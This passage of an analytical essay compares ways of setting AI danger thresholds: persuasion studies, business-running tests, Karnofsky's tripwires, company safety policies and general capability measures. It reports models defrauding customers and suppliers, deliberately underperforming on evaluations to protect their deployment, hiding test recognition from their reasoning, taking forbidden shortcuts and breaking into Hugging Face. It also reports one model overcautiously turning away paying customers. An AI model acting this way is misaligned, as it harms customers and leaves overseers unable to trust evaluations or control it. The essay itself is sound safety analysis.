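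Political persuasion depends much less on human-likeness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The measure of persuasion was the difference, in percentage points, between these participants' final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

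They also varied the models' instructions at random. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.34 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.60. Two approaches that were more personal did worse than the basic instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens before arguing. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

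Training also mattered. In one experiment, the team built a second model to send whichever of at least 12 draft replies it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of the far larger GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the persuasive effect came mainly from the amount of information the models gave and from training them to persuade. The study did not vary how human the models seemed, so human-likeness may add something. But it would be hard to combine with the best technique, which was telling the model to use facts. Under that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and I doubt many judges would mistake it for a 19-year-old who answers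 in under five words. A developer who used an imitation test to check for persuasion would be looking for nearly the opposite of the behaviour that persuaded best.

Emotional dependence doesn't require deception. ELIZA's users in the 1960s knew that it was a program, and some still asked to consult it in private. The computer scientist Alan Kay told the Royal Society meeting that its creator, Weizenbaum, had been shocked by how quickly such a simple program could affect normal people. Jones and Bergen worry that "counterfeit people", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term, could later replace some human company and give their owners influence over users' opinions. That is plausible, but their experiment measured a choice made after five minutes, not attachment.

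### Testing action instead of conversation

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wanted to replace the Turing test with one that scores what a machine does. *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023) reports that he thought it "totally unclear" whether the original test was a meaningful milestone, because it doesn't show whether a system can plan. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Humans could approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman thought an AI might be able to do this within two years, and he meant the test partly as a warning that AI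 had entered a new phase.

The two years ended in the summer of 2025. In January 2026, Suleyman was still calling an AI turning $100,000 into $1 million the next big milestone, and he now specified that the AI must make the money legally (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

Models have done well in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 to run a simulated vending machine for a year, with suppliers who may try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. That is a higher multiple than Suleyman asked for, though $500 is easier to multiply than the $100,000 in his test.

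Real customers have been much harder to win. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and described the result as a failure that came close to success. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions that Wall Street Journal reporters had talked another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

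The closest trial to Suleyman's proposal so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three leading models each started five businesses of their own devising, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a browser and the ability to create helper agents. The models could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

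| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Three days is a short time to build a business, and Suleyman allowed months. Oddly, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least, while Claude Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales but ranked second because its advertising cost more than it earned. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule so literally.

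An earning test ranks the two hypothetical systems better, since the charming chatbot could not run a supply chain. But it still isn't a reliable measure of danger. The hacking agent might earn nothing because it has no talent for retail, or because it is too cautious to click "I agree."

A model can succeed by being dishonest. In a separate trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each model received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours none had any revenue, but one of them, Qwen 3.8, had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. If the strangers had paid, the model would have multiplied its money fortyfold, which is why Suleyman needed the word "legally". Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived their simulated suppliers. Claude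 Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Records of this behaviour are probably more useful for judging danger than the final bank balance.

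## The case for thresholds built from specific routes to harm

Many people who work on AI safety choose milestones by starting from a particular harm. They write a threat model for it and look for the step that stops most people from causing that harm today. The milestone is the ability to get someone past that step. An imitation test or an earning test starts from an achievement instead, so somebody then has to argue that machines capable of it are also dangerous.

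*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out how to choose such milestones. Holden Karnofsky wrote it at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, when AI companies had published tripwires without explaining how they chose them. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His tripwires would bind both companies, so readers have reason to check whether he made them too lenient, and he gives the reasoning they need to do so.

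He wants tripwires for what he calls if-then commitments, which require a developer to have agreed protections in place once a model has the capability, or else delay the model's release or development. One attraction is that people who disagree about the future can make the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability in thirty years gives up little by agreeing now on how to respond to it.

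### Five criteria and six tripwires

Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good tripwire:

1. It has a plausible threat model. If a developer released a model with this capability widely and without special protections, the model would add to the risks society already faces.
2. The protections are hard to build. If a quick, cheap fix exists, the developer should just apply it. Hard protections include making a model refuse reliably when determined users try to trick it, and stopping spies from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
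3. Without those protections, the potential damage is very high.
4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of a *limit evaluation*, the hardest test of the capability that anyone could practicably run.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The third criterion removes many real harms from the list. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and he accounted for how society would react. He gives fraud as an example of a threat that may do less damage than it first seems likely to, because early losses would lead banks to spend more on detection. For scale, he cites estimates of trillions of dollars in lost output from COVID-19 and about $10 billion in damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack.

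To satisfy the fifth criterion, he mostly kept to abilities that some humans already have, and he imagined the AI as a remote worker who can write, plan and program but can't visit a building. Six candidates remained.

| Tripwire capability | Limit evaluation | Potential damage |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert well enough to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model | Trillions of dollars |
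| Raising the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states to the level of top experts in 2023 | Staff typical of second-tier programmes attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts | Possibly more than a natural pandemic |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Persuasion experts use the model to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote | Hard to quantify |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services | Professionals attempt very difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part | Hard to estimate |
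| Finding valuable new software flaws, or ways to exploit them, dramatically faster | Specialists use the model, and testers measure how much faster they find flaws | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | The model attempts tasks from AI researchers' daily work | Speculative, up to human extinction |

Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and says the damage case for the two hacking tripwires is probably weaker than for some of the others. A more general weakness is that the figures describe only how bad a disaster would be, while the case for costly protections also depends on how much a model raises its probability. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a model that raises the yearly chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point adds $10 billion a year in expected damage. If it raises the chance by a thousandth of a point, it adds $100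 million. The table is compatible with either number. Karnofsky acknowledges that no analysis of these threats had yet become an in-depth public report.

### Limit evaluations and cheaper tests

In the ideal experiment for the first tripwire, researchers would give talented novices some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Because nobody can run that experiment, a limit evaluation replaces the weapon with something harmless that poses the same kind of difficulty. The idea has a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

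A model that passes a limit evaluation might still lack the dangerous capability, because success in a controlled setting doesn't guarantee success outside it. But no harder test would be available to settle this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and put the protections in place.

Limit evaluations are slow and expensive, so developers also need cheap tests. His rule for designing one is that passing it should be a prerequisite for passing the limit evaluation. Write T for having the tripwire capability, L for passing the limit evaluation and C for passing the cheap test. The design assumes

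T ⇒ L ⇒ C, and therefore not C ⇒ not L ⇒ not T.

A model that fails the simpler test would also fail the limit evaluation and so lacks the capability, but passing meets only one of many requirements. For example, a model that can't answer exam questions about a field is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through months of work in it, but many models that can answer them would still be useless as guides.

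In practice, these implications hold only most of the time. Suppose that 95% of models with the dangerous capability would pass the limit evaluation, and that 95% of those would also pass the simpler test. Then the simpler test is sure to catch only about 90% of the dangerous models.

Easy tests also become less useful as models improve. In 2024, models still failed many of them, which was reassuring under almost any interpretation of the threshold. Once every new model passes an easy test, passing neither reassures nor clearly indicates danger. Several companies have reached that stage with biology, as they showed in 2025 when they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

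### One tripwire from start to finish

Persuasion is a good worked example because a researcher can describe every step without giving anyone dangerous information. When Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited customers from using their models for political persuasion. In this threat model, if an AI model became much cheaper and better at persuasion than human campaigners, a campaign that broke the rules or used a stolen model would gain an advantage over one that obeyed. Repeated across many countries, this could systematically favour unscrupulous candidates.

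The cost of changing people's minds limits such a campaign today, so the tripwire is a dramatic rise in the number of people who change their views or votes per dollar spent. For the limit evaluation, professional persuaders would build the best AI-based strategy they could. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to that strategy or to a traditional one, then compare the cost per changed vote with published estimates for television advertising and canvassing.

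An easy first test is whether a conversation with the model changes the opinions of people who have agreed to take part. A model that fails won't persuade voters who can close the chat window. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments easily passed a test of this kind.

That result does not settle most of the limit evaluation. Suppose a conversation costs ten cents to run and changes one vote in a hundred, but the campaign must spend $5 on advertising to get each voter to start one. Each changed vote then costs $510, of which $500 goes to advertising. Halving the cost of running the model would save only $5.

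Two of the leading companies have no tripwire for persuasion, even though its limit evaluation is unusually practical. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it would handle persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations, outside its framework for severe risks. Anthropic's current policy has no persuasion threshold either.

### The companies' thresholds and what changed

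Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.
- A model could replace the scarce experts needed for *novel* weapons of this kind. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could then do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.
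- People rely heavily on a model that has extensive access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. This threshold depends on how people use the model as well as on what it can do.
- A model could automate, or dramatically accelerate, research in fields where fast progress might upset international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research.

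The policy has no threshold for hacking. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls. For novel weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider set of uses. At the sabotage threshold, it promises to describe its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public risk reports. The research threshold brings the most commitments, including logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble.

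These promises are weaker than the earlier ones. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company had committed from the start to pause development if it couldn't protect a model adequately. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will still delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse.

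Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. That may be true, but the promise for the most dangerous capabilities has changed from "if X, then Y" to "if X, then Y provided that others do the same, and otherwise we will publish an explanation".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, defines two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

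The Critical level was first tested in practice in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition for hacking. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, met this threshold, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

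OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that kind is still on hold. A new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI attributed these measures partly to Astra and partly to a separate incident, in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

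This is good evidence that a tripwire can affect a company's behaviour even when a competitive product is at stake. It is weaker evidence of planning, and an if-then commitment is meant to prepare the response before the threshold is reached. When the framework came out in 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. In August 2026, the company was still defining new security requirements while many Astra workloads stood idle.

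Google DeepMind calls its tripwires "critical capability levels". In the 2024 wording Karnofsky quotes, one described a model that significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, compared with other available means. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that all three companies tie decisions about deployment, safeguards and monitoring to thresholds of this type.

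Anthropic and OpenAI are also moving from fixed lists of safeguards towards written arguments. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, and now asks what case a developer would have to make that the risk is low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documents, loosely modelled on those in aviation and nuclear power, before any further frontier training of the kind OpenAI had paused. A written argument can cover more than a test score, but a motivated author can also explain away an awkward result more easily than a failed test.

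### When a low score means low ability

The chain from the cheap test to the tripwire breaks if elicitation is poor or the model holds back.

Poor elicitation is the more ordinary problem. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. But allowing repeated attempts can change the result a great deal. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, while an attacker who can recognise a good answer may be able to keep trying until the model produces one.

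It's hard to say how much effort is enough. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave numbers, such as spending 1% of computing power on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer for further scaling. The company dropped them in 2024 because the science didn't support such precise figures, and now aims to match the effort it expects from adversaries. That standard is right in principle, but the developer has to guess how hard adversaries will try, and they can continue long after the tests have finished.

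In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks testers to report two effects that distort scores in opposite directions. A model may refuse a task it could do, which hides its ability, or exploit a flaw in the scoring and get credit for a task it can't do.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is a harder problem because better prompting may not reveal it. In March 2026, OpenAI published research on its model o3 with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models. Over one stretch of capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training itself had included no alignment tests. In tests of engineering ability, o3 never wrote this, but over the same stretch it reasoned more often about how graders or monitors might judge its work.

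In one experiment, the researchers gave o3 a set of questions and let it learn that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. The model underperformed on purpose in 1.7% of runs at the end of that training stage, and in 10.8% of runs in the released version. The researchers also tested the opposite rule, where a low score blocked deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated increased during training only under the first rule, when the model could gain from doing badly.

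At a rate of 10.8%, a careful tester could still repeat the test and see the full ability in most runs. The experiment also made the incentive unusually obvious. However, a real tripwire creates the same incentive, because a high score leads to restrictions. The companies publish their policies, so future models could learn about them from ordinary training text.

Reports on later models give similar evidence. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found that Meta's model Muse Spark more often mentioned being tested than any model Apollo had examined before. Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning and sometimes underperformed to protect its own deployment. The post adds that another model, Mythos, recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing this in its written reasoning. Researchers discovered it only by examining the model's internal workings.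 If that becomes common, testers will no longer be able to detect the problem by reading what a model writes.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes a section on test recognition. According to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators seem to expect. OpenAI therefore also monitors models in training and in internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

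Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. Some of the gap may come from models guessing a test's purpose wrongly.

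*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which a single sentence had more effect. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began by mentioning that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took the shortcut in 57% of runs without that sentence and 53% with it. The result is very tentative, according to peralice.

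Both studies measured behavior, but company thresholds mostly concern ability. There is less evidence that models deliberately hide abilities, and much of it comes from staged situations that gave the model an explicit reason to fail. Everyday use is also a partial check, since a model that hid its programming skill from testers would also have to hide it from the engineers who work with it all day, or they would notice the difference. This check is much weaker for weapons biology, where few legitimate users ask for the dangerous skill.

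### Vague thresholds that companies set for themselves

These thresholds depend mostly on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", which two honest testers could read differently. Karnofsky proposed limit evaluations to fix this by translating the wording into an experiment. The companies have mostly avoided committing to specific tests. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests change too often. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

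Anthropic's threshold for AI research is an example. In February 2026, the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic rewrote its policy that month, clarified the threshold in April and revised it again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. That decision is defensible, but Anthropic made it when its models were already close enough to the threshold to make the question urgent.

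A cautious developer can make a vague threshold safer by acting as soon as it can't rule out that a model has the capability, as OpenAI did with Astra. But the developer decides how cautiously to interpret its own threshold, and it loses money if it interprets it cautiously.

Outsiders have begun to get some influence. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) has published a document explaining how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review by another outside group. Both pilots examine how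 models behave, but neither gives outsiders a vote on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Better tests wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Karnofsky's principle is that the damage protections are expected to prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful products. Many of the benefits go to the company and its customers, but most of the people who would die in a pandemic haven't agreed to the risk. Karnofsky accepts that judgements about risk tolerance will play a large part and wants the public to have a say. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's oversight trust must also approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable.

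Almost any company could use that argument to excuse itself. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models without protections, and an attacker needs only one of them. If one company adds protections, the attacker can use another company's model and the risk barely falls, so each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. Yet most of the risk would disappear if all four added them. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and recommends outside oversight of all the relevant developers. Only somebody with authority over all four can require them all to add protections, which is a good reason for governments to decide how much risk is acceptable.

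### Routes to harm that nobody listed

A threshold built from a threat model can only cover harms that somebody thought of. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A harm that nobody knows how to measure, or one that builds up slowly and can be remedied, doesn't qualify however large it might become.

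The Hugging Face break-in shows a different kind of gap. Hacking was on OpenAI's list, but the company misjudged where, and at what level, it would first cause trouble. Its main monitoring covered models in internal use and in its most important training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had not rated that model Critical, its highest level. The first model to receive that rating was Astra, which OpenAI designated later and which was not involved in the break-in.

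Defenders of the approach can reply that developers can add to the list, and that one tripwire may warn of several dangers. Karnofsky included AI research partly because a model that can automate it may soon be able to do research in other fields, such as robotics or surveillance. He also suggested tripwires for planning, coordination and evading oversight. These abilities could contribute to many harms, including ones that nobody has described yet, so a developer who wanted to track them would need some measure of general capability.

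## The case for one scale of general capability

If dangerous abilities rise together with general ability, a developer can track one number instead of writing a test for every route to harm. They plausibly do rise together. Breaking into a network, planning months of laboratory work and running a fraud involve largely different subjects, but each requires a system to follow a long plan, notice its own mistakes and produce code or text that works. Language models learn most of these skills from the same training. When a developer improves that training, the model tends to get better at chemistry, programming and persuasion together, whether or not the developer intended it.

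Measuring general capability with one number would cost much less than running a laboratory trial with volunteers. Some general measures are also available before or during training, when a developer can still change its plans. And a general measure might rise before a danger that nobody had thought to list emerged.

Four candidates get most of the attention: training compute, composite benchmark indices, the length of task a model can complete, and perplexity.

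### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For language models, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed as human, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion weights, that comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

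A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Lawmakers have therefore set compute thresholds in statutes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so LLaMa-3.1-405B exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

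Caputo (2025) objects in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws with thresholds on training compute largely assume developers improve models by scaling up *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, and on letting models reason at length before they answer. These thresholds don't count the computing power a model uses while it reasons for a customer.

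Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for a fixed compute threshold. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in one year would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and the threshold would miss it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 already took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but that would burden developers who used a lot of compute to train mediocre models.

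Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, but it may still be a good measure of what a company could do next. Anthropic's chief science officer thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### Composite benchmark indices

A composite index combines many benchmark scores into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It takes a curve that psychologists use for human test takers, σ(a(θ − b)), and applies it to whole benchmarks. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a steepness a. Epoch AI fits these values to all the known scores at once.

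A single scale lets us compare models that took different tests. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 3, both with steepness 1. Model X scores 73% on the easy benchmark and model Y scores 50% on the hard one. The curve puts X's capability at 1 and Y's at 3, so Y is much stronger despite its lower score. X should score about 12% on the hard benchmark.

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ivanov cites figures in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that put the best models' gains at about 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the 20 points between the two models represent a little over a year of progress.

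An index of this kind counts improvements from every stage of training, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks as leading models become too good for the old ones. But it can only be calculated once a model is good enough to test, and developers can train towards the benchmarks in it. The index also gives every model a single ability score, even if the model is excellent at biology and hopeless at hacking. It therefore assumes that one scale can describe a model's general capability, which is the premise its users would most like to check.

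### The task horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The quantity h is the *task horizon*, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model's own working time doesn't enter into it, and may be only a few minutes.

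People often read too much into a horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon and β = 1 succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. To get 99% success, its user has to stick to tasks of about two and a half minutes. The success rate that matters depends on the threat. A hacker who can try again after a failure may be satisfied with 20%, but a model trying to sabotage its developer without getting caught would need a rate much closer to 99%.

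In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, and newer models are stronger.

That interval is so wide because the model failed too few of the tasks. The horizon can saturate even though hours have no upper limit, because testers run out of tasks that are long enough. To measure a horizon of two weeks, they would need plenty of tasks that take a skilled person at least that long, and would have to pay people to do them.

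Critics also object that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and can be scored automatically, whereas real work involves unclear goals, missing information and other people. The human completion times are hard to interpret too, because an engineer who already knows a codebase may finish in an hour what takes an equally skilled outsider a day. A model's horizon also depends on the type of task. METR has found much shorter horizons when models operate a computer through its screen than when they write software. A model with a long software horizon may well be good at hacking, which is similar work, but that horizon is weaker evidence about its ability in wet-lab biology.

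### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model a passage it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next words. If the model typically gives the next word a probability of ⅛, its perplexity is 8, and it is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Some words can be harder to predict than others. For example, probabilities of ½ and 1/32 also have a geometric mean of ⅛ (the square root of 1/64), so the perplexity is again 8.

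A lower perplexity is better, and 1 would be perfect. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called log-perplexity or *pretraining loss*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports a perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models, but these figures must be logarithms, because perplexity can't go below 1. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to less than 2.3.

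Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist at OpenAI, argues for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In his view, training a model means training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and most other techniques only use the intelligence that this process creates. Compression and prediction are equivalent because text that a model expects takes less space to store. At a perplexity of 8, each word needs three bits on average. Good prediction might require intelligence, since predicting the last line of a proof can require working out the proof.

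Perplexity also has an advantage if models learn to underperform on purpose. Testers compute it from the probabilities a raw model assigns to ordinary text, before the model is trained to act as an assistant or pursue goals. At that stage, the model has had much less chance to learn what a test is for, or that a high score might lead to restrictions.

OpenAI's figures line up with growing abilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But the matches so far were made after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody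 had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Using the scale to warn of danger requires that prediction. A developer who sets a limit at 0.70 doesn't know whether the first model able to design a weapon will arrive at 0.72 or 0.65.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/64. Another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/8. Both gave the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 64 per token and the second has 8. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total log probability by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. They would also have to agree on which text to use, and companies would have to keep it out of their training data.

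### The argument over a perplexity limit

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026) and proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes the next threshold.

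They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". However, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all.

Perplexity is also an odd choice for a limit defined relative to people. Language models have predicted the next word better than humans for years, even when they were much worse than humans at almost any job. The scale therefore has no obvious point that represents human ability, so somebody would have to use other tests to find one.

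Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

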